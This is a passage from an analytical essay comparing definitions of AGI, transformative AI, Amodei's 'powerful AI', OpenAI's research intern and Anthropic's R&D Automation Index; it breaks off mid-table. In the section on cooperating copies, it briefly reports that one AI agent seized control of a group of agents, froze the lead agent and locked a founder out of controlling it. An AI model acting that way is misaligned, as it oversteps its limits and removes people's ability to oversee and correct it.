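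Microsoft's Satya Nadella suggested a lower figure in February 2025. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Satya Nadella*, he dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." Moments earlier he had also mentioned 7 per cent, and 5 per cent after inflation for the developed world, so the figure was not exact. Later, in GeekWire's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has a formula to gauge the long-term success* (2025), he said that AGI would have arrived when the developed world was growing at 10 per cent. The US economy grew by 2.8 per cent in 2024.

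These rates are easier to compare as doubling times. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Annual growth | Years for output to double | Output after 25 years, if today's is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.6 |
| 3% | 23 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 10.8 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 95 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 706 |

At today's rates, an economy roughly doubles in a generation. Annual growth of 10 per cent, Nadella's figure, would make it almost eleven times as large after 25 years, and growth at the lower end of Cotra's range would make it about 95 times as large. Both invoke the industrial revolution, but they describe very different rates of growth, which would call for very different preparations.

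Nadella thought that 10 per cent might have been the peak growth rate of the industrial revolution, which is doubtful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), put average growth below 3 per cent a year and think the remarkable thing was that it lasted for decades. Nadella didn't specify how long 10 per cent growth would have to last, and one year of it after a deep recession would show very little.

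The economist Anton Korinek, reviewing a paper on explosive growth, asked "growth in what?" and pointed out that economists define gross domestic product from a human point of view (*Comments on GWP Growth*). If AI systems mostly produced things for other AI systems, it isn't obvious how much of that activity the figure should include. Conversely, a cheap pill that replaced years of expensive treatment could reduce measured output while making people much better off. AI Snake Oil treats this as less of a concern, arguing that a qualitative change in the growth rate is a good proxy for whatever fundamental change in the economy one has in mind.

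### What the definition gains

The definition covers narrow systems with very large effects. Karnofsky imagined AI that analyses scientific papers, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. It might be very bad at running a shop or comforting a child, and most definitions of AGI would exclude it, but a funder worried about the consequences would still want to know that it was coming. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also allow for many separate services, rather than one general system, that together do most economically relevant tasks.

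This definition of transformative AI also leaves out some systems that could count as AGI. AI Impacts gives the example of a system that can substitute for one person but costs ten billion dollars, which would probably transform very little.

A definition based on AI's effect on the world can be applied without settling whether a machine really understands anything, and a company can't meet it by choosing an easy test. Nadella preferred growth as the criterion for the second reason. He was not neutral, because the AGI clause was still in force in February 2025 and Microsoft stood to gain from a criterion that nobody would meet soon.

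### Confirmation comes late

Open Philanthropy forecast when developments in AI would more or less lock in a transformation. It explains this with the example of Britain in 1810, when the eventual effects of industrialisation may have been essentially guaranteed, even though most of them had yet to happen. Someone living there at the time would have had great difficulty telling that an industrial revolution was under way. On this reading, decades could pass between AI becoming transformative and anyone being able to confirm it.

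Even then, someone has to decide what caused the change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that a single technology caused either the agricultural or the industrial revolution, and suspect that clusters of technologies did, together with other social factors. If growth rose tenfold in the 2040s, after cheap fusion power and much better software had both arrived, the software might be essential to the boom without making up a larger share of the economy than it does now. Economists could argue for a long time about whether it was "transformative AI" or just one of several causes.

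The definition also mixes capability with adoption. The same model could be transformative in a country that rebuilt its hospitals and factories around it, but not in one that used it only to answer emails. Knowing that AI is not yet transformative is thus not enough to tell whether the models are too weak or the users too slow, and these problems call for different responses.

For anyone who has to prepare, the most serious drawback of defining transformative AI by its effects is probably the lack of warning. Lesser effects might come first and serve as an alarm, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that radical change could also arrive without them. Karnofsky later proposed looking at trends. *Are we trending toward transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, recalls that in January 2020 there were few cases of COVID-19 and no sense of a global emergency, but some people extrapolated from the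 exponential growth in cases and saw one coming. This approach is reasonable, but epidemiologists were measuring the spread of the disease itself, while AI forecasters have to use test scores or computing power and then argue separately that these lead to economic change.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think this last link is weak. In their view, the atomic bomb made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and its consequences were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. In AI Snake Oil they argue that no capability threshold has special significance, and that businesses and governments have no reason to act when a company announces that it has crossed one.

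Narayanan and Kapoor divide technical change into stages. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, illustrates them with law firms. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting large numbers of firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because firms have to retrain staff and reorganise work, and laws and norms have to change. It took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, so they think even a sudden jump in what models can do would reach the economy gradually and at different times in different industries.

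They also apply this to OpenAI's definition. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which society shouldn't and won't do. They therefore regard outperforming humans at most valuable work as a property of the world, and call it a category error to test for it in a laboratory. This goes a little too far, because a laboratory test can establish that a system designs trials as well as medical researchers do, even if it can't establish that AI has replaced them. That is worth knowing before deciding what to permit. Their objection is stronger against people who use such a result to date economic change.

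Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI is a "normal technology" doesn't depend on models being poor. After GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some of them came round to the normal-technology view. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a single product update was a strange reason to change one's mind about AI's whole trajectory. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model is not much evidence against their view.

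Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest for technologies that can have large effects without spreading through the economy. A government can install a surveillance system, and an army can deploy autonomous weapons, without waiting for millions of firms to reorganise. Karnofsky's definition deliberately includes such technologies, while Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI for a later essay.

### Whether AI could shorten the delay

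People who expect faster change mostly rely on Karnofsky's science route, which he later named PASTA. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* defines PASTA as AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement. Cold Takes' *Most Important Century* argues that such systems could cause explosive growth. The history of electricity would then be a poor guide to the pace of change, because people had to invent the machines that ran on electricity, while AI might design the products and working methods that its own adoption requires. It might also improve AI itself, and the companies that build it could use the results at once.

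How much this would help depends on which stage takes the most time. Suppose a technology needs two years of invention, three of product development and 25 of diffusion. If AI makes the first two stages ten times faster, the total falls from 30 years to 25.5, a saving of only 15 per cent. If it also halves the time for diffusion, the total is 13 years. So the reply holds only if AI speeds up adoption as well as research, for instance because firms can take on AI workers without reorganising around them. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements". They also deny that a shortage of new findings holds science back, and expect the weakest sector to limit long-term growth.

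Early evidence from 2026 fits slow diffusion better. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026. It found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32 per cent when larger employers are given more weight. Firms expected the first figure to reach 22 per cent within six months. If it kept rising by four points every half-year, it would take nine years to reach 90 per cent, and even firms that used AI only for marketing would count towards that total. More than half of the adopters used AI in three functions or fewer. Only 2 per cent reported employment reductions.

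The survey provides less evidence on output. Bonney and colleagues find that firms which use AI more broadly tend to perform better, but this may be because successful firms have more money to experiment with. Even on the generous assumption that AI raised output by 10 per cent at every firm that used it, and that those firms produced 32 per cent of the total, the economy would see a one-time gain of 3.2 per cent. Raising growth from 2.5 per cent to Nadella's 10 per cent would require an extra 7.5 percentage points every year.

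The faster view is about systems that can do most research by themselves, so none of this refutes it. Adoption had already reached 50 to 60 per cent in very large firms in information, professional services and finance, so the national average may also be a poor guide to the industries that matter most for research. But the survey is evidence against the simpler idea that capable models spread through the economy unaided.

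Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about AI research, a significant part of which AI already automates. They expect data, computing costs and researchers' habit of crowding into popular ideas to slow progress. But they allow that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build steadily better successors, might be possible, and they want early warning systems for it. Sarma and colleagues regard the extent to which AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and want the leading laboratories to track it by standard methods. AI Snake Oil argues that a definition of AGI wouldn't provide this warning, because a system might meet the definition while still being far from recursive self-improvement, or be close to it without meeting the definition.

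## Dario Amodei's definition of powerful AI

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, separates the date when an AI system becomes capable from the date when it changes the economy, which is useful if new technology takes years to spread. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wanted to describe what AI might do for medicine, poverty and government in the five to ten years after it crossed a threshold he called "powerful AI". He gave this threshold six properties. He repeated them almost unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where they describe the level of AI at which he starts to worry about civilisation.

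1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
2. It has every interface that a remote worker has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable people in the world.
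3. It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and do them by itself, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, which take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on separate tasks or together, as people do.

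Amodei's definition is mostly a functional endpoint. He expects powerful AI to resemble today's language models but allows for a different design. The first property comes closest to a concept definition, because he explains "intelligence" as a general ability to solve problems in many domains. He leaves aside the debate about whether it is one ability or several. The fifth property depends on the owner's chips as well as on the model. A model that met the other five would not qualify if its owner could run only a thousand copies. METR's definition of AGI has no such requirement.

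Amodei avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and thinks it has gathered hype and "sci-fi baggage". He uses "powerful AI" instead, and offers "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as an alternative. He objects partly because he believes a science-fiction tone makes people take claims about AI less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about which future is desirable.

Amodei's list is more specific than most definitions of AGI, but people remember his summary of it, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is easy to misread. In January 2026 he asked readers to imagine a country of, "say, 50 million people", all far more capable than any Nobel laureate. The headline of a Fortune report, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), presented this thought experiment as a prediction that every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel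 laureates.

### How many geniuses are in the country?

Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at 50 million, but the fifth property allows a rough comparison. The number of full-time workers the copies could replace is the number of copies, multiplied by their speed relative to a human's, multiplied by the ratio of their working hours to a full-time employee's. A copy that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as an employee who works about 40.

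| Copies | At 10 times human speed | At 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 42 million workers | 420 million workers |
| 5 million | 210 million workers | 2.1 billion workers |
| 10 million | 420 million workers | 4.2 billion workers |

The lowest figure is about the population of a medium-sized country, and the highest is about half the world's population. Both fit "millions" of copies at "10 to 100 times" human speed. The extremes at the bottom right are less likely, because running more copies on the same chips usually slows each one down.

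Fifty million is close to the lowest figure. It would almost exactly match a million copies at ten times human speed if human workers, allowing for holidays, worked 1,750 hours a year. This is probably a coincidence, because Amodei adds the speed separately, saying that this country takes ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. On that reading, 50 million copies do the work of 2.1 billion people. In the same sentence he writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster" than humans, which is above the range in his definition. At 200 times human speed, the country would do the work of 42 billion people.

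Amodei based his estimate of speed on how quickly AI systems in 2024 could read a page (a couple of seconds) and write one (perhaps 20 seconds). Those figures don't measure how long a system takes to finish a job. If it writes 30 pages of reasoning for every page it delivers, each delivered page takes ten minutes, and a person who has to send it back twice will wait half an hour.

Scientists also spend much of their time waiting. Suppose a project needs 1,000 hours of thought and 1,000 hours for cells to grow. A system that thinks ten times faster than a person finishes in 1,100 hours instead of 2,000, and one that thinks a hundred times faster finishes in 1,010. The tenfold increase in speed that raises the table's figure from 42 million workers to 420 million saves this project only 90 hours. Amodei makes the same point with the example of an air force that has run out of planes, where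 hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He guesses that many more talented researchers could speed up the major discoveries in biology by ten times or more, which is still far less than the increase in the number of researchers.

Finally, the calculation treats a million copies as a million different people. Copies of one model will tend to misread the same experiment in the same way, so each additional copy adds less than another independent scientist would. Developers could train groups of copies for particular tasks, as Amodei suggests, which would reduce this problem but probably not eliminate it.

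### What the list leaves open

Amodei introduces powerful AI as a model "with the following properties", which suggests that it needs all six. Read strictly, this would exclude a system that had cured several cancers but could run in only 50,000 copies. The dangers he describes also depend on different properties. For example, someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs expert advice, but not millions of copies of the model. Amodei thinks that an uneven set of abilities "may not ultimately matter" because models are improving fairly uniformly. That forecast doesn't settle whether a model with only some of the properties counts as powerful AI in the meantime.

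Amodei's definition compares the system with different people for different properties. It has to beat a Nobel laureate at intellectual work and the best people in the world at using a computer, but it only has to handle long tasks as a smart employee would. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is the hardest of these standards to test. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, programming or engineering, and the prizes reward particular achievements, not general ability. The phrase could also mean either that the system beats a typical laureate in each field or that it beats the field's leading specialist. Under the first reading, it could qualify in most fields by being better than an amateur, since a laureate may have no skill outside their own field. The second reading sets an extremely high standard. Amodei's examples suggest that he means something close to the second, but he doesn't say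 who would judge whether a novel is "extremely good".

In the third property, a task that "takes weeks" could take weeks of a person's time or weeks of the system's, which could amount to years of human work. At 100 times human speed, a system that ran for one week without stopping would do 16,800 hours of human work, or about eight years in a full-time job. At ten times human speed, it would do about ten months' work.

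Amodei's definition doesn't set a required success rate either. He cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take humans about four hours with 50 per cent reliability, but the definition doesn't specify whether 50 per cent would be enough. This omission matters more when there are many copies. If a million copies each finish one task a day and 99.9 per cent of the results are right, somebody still has to find the thousand faulty ones every day.

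*Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a short commentary named after the essay, objects that Amodei leaves out robust generalisation, abstraction and world models (internal representations of how things work). This is a weaker criticism, because a functional endpoint doesn't have to list the abilities behind it. These abilities may be necessary for the six properties, but a system that outperformed laureates across most fields would presumably have whichever of them it needed.

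### The list against the evidence of late 2026

No single test covers all six properties. The verdicts below apply the wording as it stands.

| Property | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel laureate | Partly met | Very strong results in mathematics, much weaker ones in fiction |
| A remote worker's interfaces | Partly met | Systems can use them, but not demonstrably better than the best people |
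| Long tasks done alone | Partly met, but untestable in full | No success rate, and no clear unit of time |
| Control of physical tools | Met | The wording requires no particular skill |
| Millions of fast copies | Speed met, number of copies hard to check | Companies rarely disclose the necessary figures |
| Copies that cooperate | Partly met | Groups of agents work together, but not dependably |

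#### Mathematics and writing

The best evidence for the first property is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. They had run several independent checkers and confirmed that the theorem stated in the code is the Riemann hypothesis.

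Their statement doesn't cover how much of the work Claude did. The evidence for that comes from Alpöge, whose account is summarised in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One step in that proof relies on calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge substituted a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that towards the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

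Claude therefore seems to have done mathematics that an expert could not do alone. But the expert chose the approach, and nobody has shown that Claude would have found it without him. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also notes that the announcement came the week Anthropic went public. That timing is a reason to want an independent account of who did what, though it has no bearing on whether the proof is correct.

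Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, reply that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, and that AI proofs have not done this. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, told reporters that no human yet fully understood the proof, though he was "super excited" that the problem had been solved. If explaining a result is part of being a great mathematician, their objection limits what the proof shows about Claude's intelligence, but it doesn't make the result any easier to find. The objection may also be weaker now, because Zvi reports in *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter on AI, that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

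Success in mathematics is a poor guide to other fields, however, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a novel is good. In late November, Zvi still judged AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had tried to get models to write detective fiction and found it very hard to get good prose from them. The researcher Dan Hendrycks disagreed, calling Google's new Gemini Neon "great at writing". This is a disagreement about taste, but if a system wrote better than a Nobel laureate, experienced readers would be unlikely to disagree about whether it could write well.

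Software is somewhere in between. Eli Tyre, another of Zvi's examples, spent 70 hours at a screen over two months building software with AI. Claude Fable estimated that the same work would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours and cost $500,000, but this was an AI model assessing work done with AI. Tyre was also still directing the work.

#### Remote work, robots and copies

Agents can already browse the web, use programs and buy things. Zvi reports that purchases made through them grew 80-fold in three months, from a tiny base, as they became useful to ordinary consumers. They are still a long way from exceeding the most capable people at everything a remote worker does. A week before that report, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. AI had not yet reached that goal, which doesn't require outperforming the best humans.

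The fourth property is the easiest to meet because software already steers cars and operates laboratory machines, and Amodei doesn't specify how well a general model would have to do these things. A more useful version would require the model to run an unfamiliar experiment as reliably as a good technician, which is much harder than sending commands to a robot.

The speed in the fifth property described systems that existed when Amodei wrote it. The number of copies is less certain, because outsiders would need to know how much computing power a company used for training and how much each copy needs. Amodei mentions that some AI companies are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. If 100 million people each used a model continuously for 15 minutes a day, an average of about a million copies would be running at once. Companies may therefore already be able to run enough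 copies of ordinary chatbots, but this doesn't show that a company could run millions of copies of its most capable and expensive model around the clock.

Copies can cooperate, but not reliably. Zvi quotes Sy Campos, whose company uses a group of AI agents, on a recent failure. A question about an old security flaw triggered content filters that stopped the lead agent from working. Another agent, running on OpenAI's Astra 6.2, then took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked one of the company's founders out of his main means of controlling it. People sometimes seize control of organisations too, but Amodei presumably meant cooperation when he described copies working together as humans would.

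If powerful AI requires all six properties, it had therefore not arrived by the end of November 2026. Someone who cared only about mathematics could reasonably conclude that it had, and Amodei's wording doesn't entirely rule out that reading.

### When Amodei and Anthropic expect it

In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though it might take much longer. Anthropic was more definite in March 2025, when it told the White House in its recommendations for the AI Action Plan that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

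By January 2026, Amodei was writing that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. He saw a "decent chance" of the short timeline and a "very strong chance" that powerful AI would come in the next few years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* omitted most of these qualifications and reported that he strongly believed the country of geniuses would exist within a year or two. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws (the observed tendency of AI to improve predictably with more computing power) held for "only a year or two longer". That points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

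Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has therefore moved from 2026 to 2027, while he has become more confident that it is close. In 2024 he described 2026 only as a possibility, so the absence of powerful AI that year wouldn't refute him. Anthropic's March 2025 statement was an expectation, which is easier to check. Its window closes in early 2027, and that date looks too early on the evidence so far, unless one reads several of the properties generously.

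Amodei's later forecasts will be harder to assess because he now wants to delay some of what he is predicting. In September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down, arguing that "even an extra year or two" before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). He didn't equate those levels with powerful AI, but a slowdown would probably delay both. If powerful AI then arrived in 2029, it would be hard to tell whether his forecast had been wrong or the slowdown had delayed it. In November, however, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

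## The automated AI researcher

OpenAI has chosen a narrower endpoint than Amodei's and given it firmer dates. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman set deadlines in October 2025 of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable researcher. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had the intern-level assistant.

Automating AI research is a narrower goal than automating most economically valuable work, because it covers one occupation and hardly any physical tasks. Even so, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) says that many experts expect full automation of AI research to speed up AI progress massively.

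### The intern and the researcher

In its announcement, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company defines a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". These include tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated AI researcher should "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment", and so make repeated improvements possible. (Alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend.)

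Neither definition requires the system to work alone. "Intern" describes how much direction the system needs rather than how hard its work is, since a real intern would struggle with many tasks that take a skilled researcher several days.

The word "well-defined" in OpenAI's definition excludes a large part of research. The question "Does this training method still help with half the data?" is well defined, and a researcher can hand it over with a list of datasets and a deadline. But "Why does this model do badly on long documents?" isn't well defined until someone has thought of several possible causes and worked out what evidence would distinguish them, and the definition leaves that work to a person.

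The definition of an intern doesn't set a success rate either. A system that completes one in five three-day tasks "can carry out" such tasks, but how useful it is depends on how quickly a person notices the four failures.

The definition of the researcher is even looser, because it doesn't specify how long or difficult the tasks must be. Read literally, it would include a system that found one small improvement to a training method under human supervision. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Heaven (2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, envisions something much more ambitious, "a whole research lab in a data center" with systems that work indefinitely and as coherently as people. OpenAI could therefore meet its own definition in March 2028 without having anything like the laboratory Pachocki describes.

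### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI said it had met the intern goal "according to our measurements", but it didn't publish a pass mark. Many of the figures in the announcement measure how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software over many steps. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, these amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

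Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day of human work. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than people worked. This is a large change in running time, but the ratio doesn't measure results. A researcher who works for eight hours while four agents run for 6.2 hours each reaches the same ratio, even if three of the agents produce nothing usable. eWeek similarly says that the figure reflects how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

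The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of agents, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

The announcement is more informative about which kinds of work agents do. OpenAI used a list of research tasks from Epoch AI, which divides the work of an AI company into six phases:

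1. **Decide** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. **Design** research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. **Build** code and datasets.
4. **Run** training and tests, and keep the hardware and deployed models working.
5. **Analyse** experiments, models and outside research.
6. **Communicate** findings, feedback and decisions.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into these phases and measured each phase in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every phase, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments as they ran. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

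Counting tokens tends to understate the importance of planning. A decision to abandon a line of research may take one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may take thousands of lines. But the conclusion that people do most of the planning doesn't depend on this count, because OpenAI also reports that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

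OpenAI also reports evidence that it describes as anecdotal. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This is still quite good evidence that agents are useful for troubleshooting, since researchers have no reason to stop asking for help unless they can get it elsewhere.

The measurement closest to the definition of an intern is agents' success rate on tasks researchers give them. OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. However, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

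Tasks of four to eight hours fit within one working day, but the intern is supposed to handle some that take a few days. OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so they probably need help even more often on the longer ones. The figure also covers only successful tasks. If agents succeed at 60 tasks out of 100, and 33 of those successes involve an intervention, they have done only 27 of the 100 without help. However, OpenAI doesn't distinguish between a researcher answering a quick question and rescuing the whole task, and a good human intern would also ask questions.

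On this evidence, OpenAI's claim is reasonable as worded, because "under human direction" allows a person to step in at any point. The evidence doesn't show that a researcher can give the system a three-day task and expect a good result, which is what many people would expect of an intern. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman left out the qualifications when he repeated the claim at a developers' event later that month.

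Willison joked that recursive self-improvement had become OpenAI's "new AGI". The comparison is fair in one respect, because OpenAI again wrote the definition, did the measuring and announced the result. It had less to gain from a generous verdict than when reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's rights, but meeting a public deadline is still good publicity. OpenAI's message also included a warning. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki published an essay at the same time about the dangers of faster progress, in which he called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

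### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Eleven days later, Anthropic published a different measure of the same kind of progress, the R&D Automation Index. It grades the company's research and development work by how much of it Claude does, with no set endpoint. The scale also comes from Epoch AI.

Epoch AI wanted to give forecasters something better to extrapolate than computing power or benchmark scores. Economists usually study automation with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks, but its tasks for computer scientists are too vague for this purpose. One is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's alternative lists more than sixty tasks for AI companies alone and gives each a grade from 0 to 5. Anthropic calls these grades AL0 to AL5. The last column below gives an invented example in which a training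 run keeps crashing.

| Grade | What the AI does | What the person does | A training run keeps crashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | Everything | An engineer reads the logs and fixes the fault |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works much as before | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error code means |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Does most of the work and reviews everything | The AI sorts the logs, and the engineer finds the fault |
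| AL3, collaborates | Large parts of the task, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the parts together | The engineer picks a likely cause, and the AI writes and tests a repair |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks for a working run and approves the AI's repair |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing | The AI notices the crash, repairs the fault and restarts the run |

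According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led (AL4) rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3, where a person still makes the decisions. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked at AL5.

"Leads" is a misleading name for AL4. In ordinary English, the leader of a research project decides what the project is for, but at AL4 a person chooses the purpose and approves the result. Ghaffary's headline, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, is even easier to misread, because readers could think Claude sets the direction of a quarter of the company's research.

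The wording of the grades also shows how little OpenAI's definitions may require. OpenAI's intern works "under human direction", much like an AI at AL3, and its automated researcher works "under human supervision", much like one at AL4. If AL4 is enough to meet the definition, Claude was already an automated AI researcher for a quarter of Anthropic's work in August 2026, about 19 months before OpenAI's deadline. OpenAI presumably means something more demanding, but its definition doesn't specify what.

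The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months may also exaggerate how much Claude improved. If a person had to step in ten times during a typical task in February and three times in August, and the boundary between AL3 and AL4 is around five, many tasks would cross it at once. An average grade would have risen more gradually.

Another difficulty is that Anthropic's own models assigned the grades, using Slack messages and other internal documents. These records are probably good evidence of who wrote the code, but poorer evidence of a conversation in which two people decided what it was for. The models might also grade other models' work too generously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. Anthropic could partly address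 this by having people grade a random sample of the same records without seeing the models' grades, and publishing how often the people and models agreed.

The share of work also depends on how the tasks are weighted, as in the invented economy of clerks, nurses and engineers. Epoch AI warns that its list of tasks might become outdated. For example, researchers write memos to explain their results to colleagues, but AI systems might communicate with one another in other ways. If memos disappeared, full automation wouldn't require a system that could write them.

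### A sustained doubling of the pace of progress

Anthropic also has a safety threshold based on results rather than on who does the work. It is met if AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2026, does not find that this has happened.

This threshold is closer to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI than to OpenAI's definition of an intern, because it concerns an effect on the world, though that effect may be limited to a single industry. Anyone applying it doesn't have to decide what counts as leading a task, but does need a measure of progress, a normal pace to compare it with, and a period long enough to count as "sustained".

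The hardest part is deciding how much of an acceleration is due to AI. The November report that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before does not establish that AI caused the doubling the threshold requires, because Anthropic's chips, staff and budget may have changed too. If progress doubled in a year when more chips and researchers would have raised it by 60 per cent without AI, then AI multiplied the pace by only 2 ÷ 1.6, or 1.25. Any verdict depends on an estimate like that 60 per cent, because nobody can rerun the year without AI.

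Anthropic's earlier judgements on automated research were open to a similar criticism. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk was therefore very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had already done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative. In its review of the same report, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's case. It criticised the survey's size and framing, and cited earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

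METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A threshold based on the pace of progress addresses this objection, because AI could double the pace while every researcher kept their job. But evidence that this threshold has been met is even harder to get. An entry-level researcher can probably tell whether Claude could do their job, but very few people can tell how quickly their whole company would be progressing without it.

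Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a broader set of measurements because benchmarks may not reflect how AI companies use AI. One is the share of research spending that goes on capital, such as chips, instead of labour. An auditor could check that share more easily than a model's assessment of a Slack message. However, the share would also rise if a company trained larger models, so a rise alone wouldn't show that AI had automated research. Chan and colleagues also ask whether automation speeds up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety, which neither OpenAI's definition nor Anthropic's doubling threshold addresses.

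### How most tasks can be automated without much acceleration

These measures can differ widely for the same laboratory, even when each is taken correctly. In an invented example, a research project used to take 1,000 hours from start to finish. Its 25 tasks are done one after another and fall into Epoch AI's six phases. An AI system now leads 17 of the tasks and does each ten times as quickly as before.

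| Phase | Tasks | Tasks AI leads | Hours before | Of which, in tasks AI now leads | Hours now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
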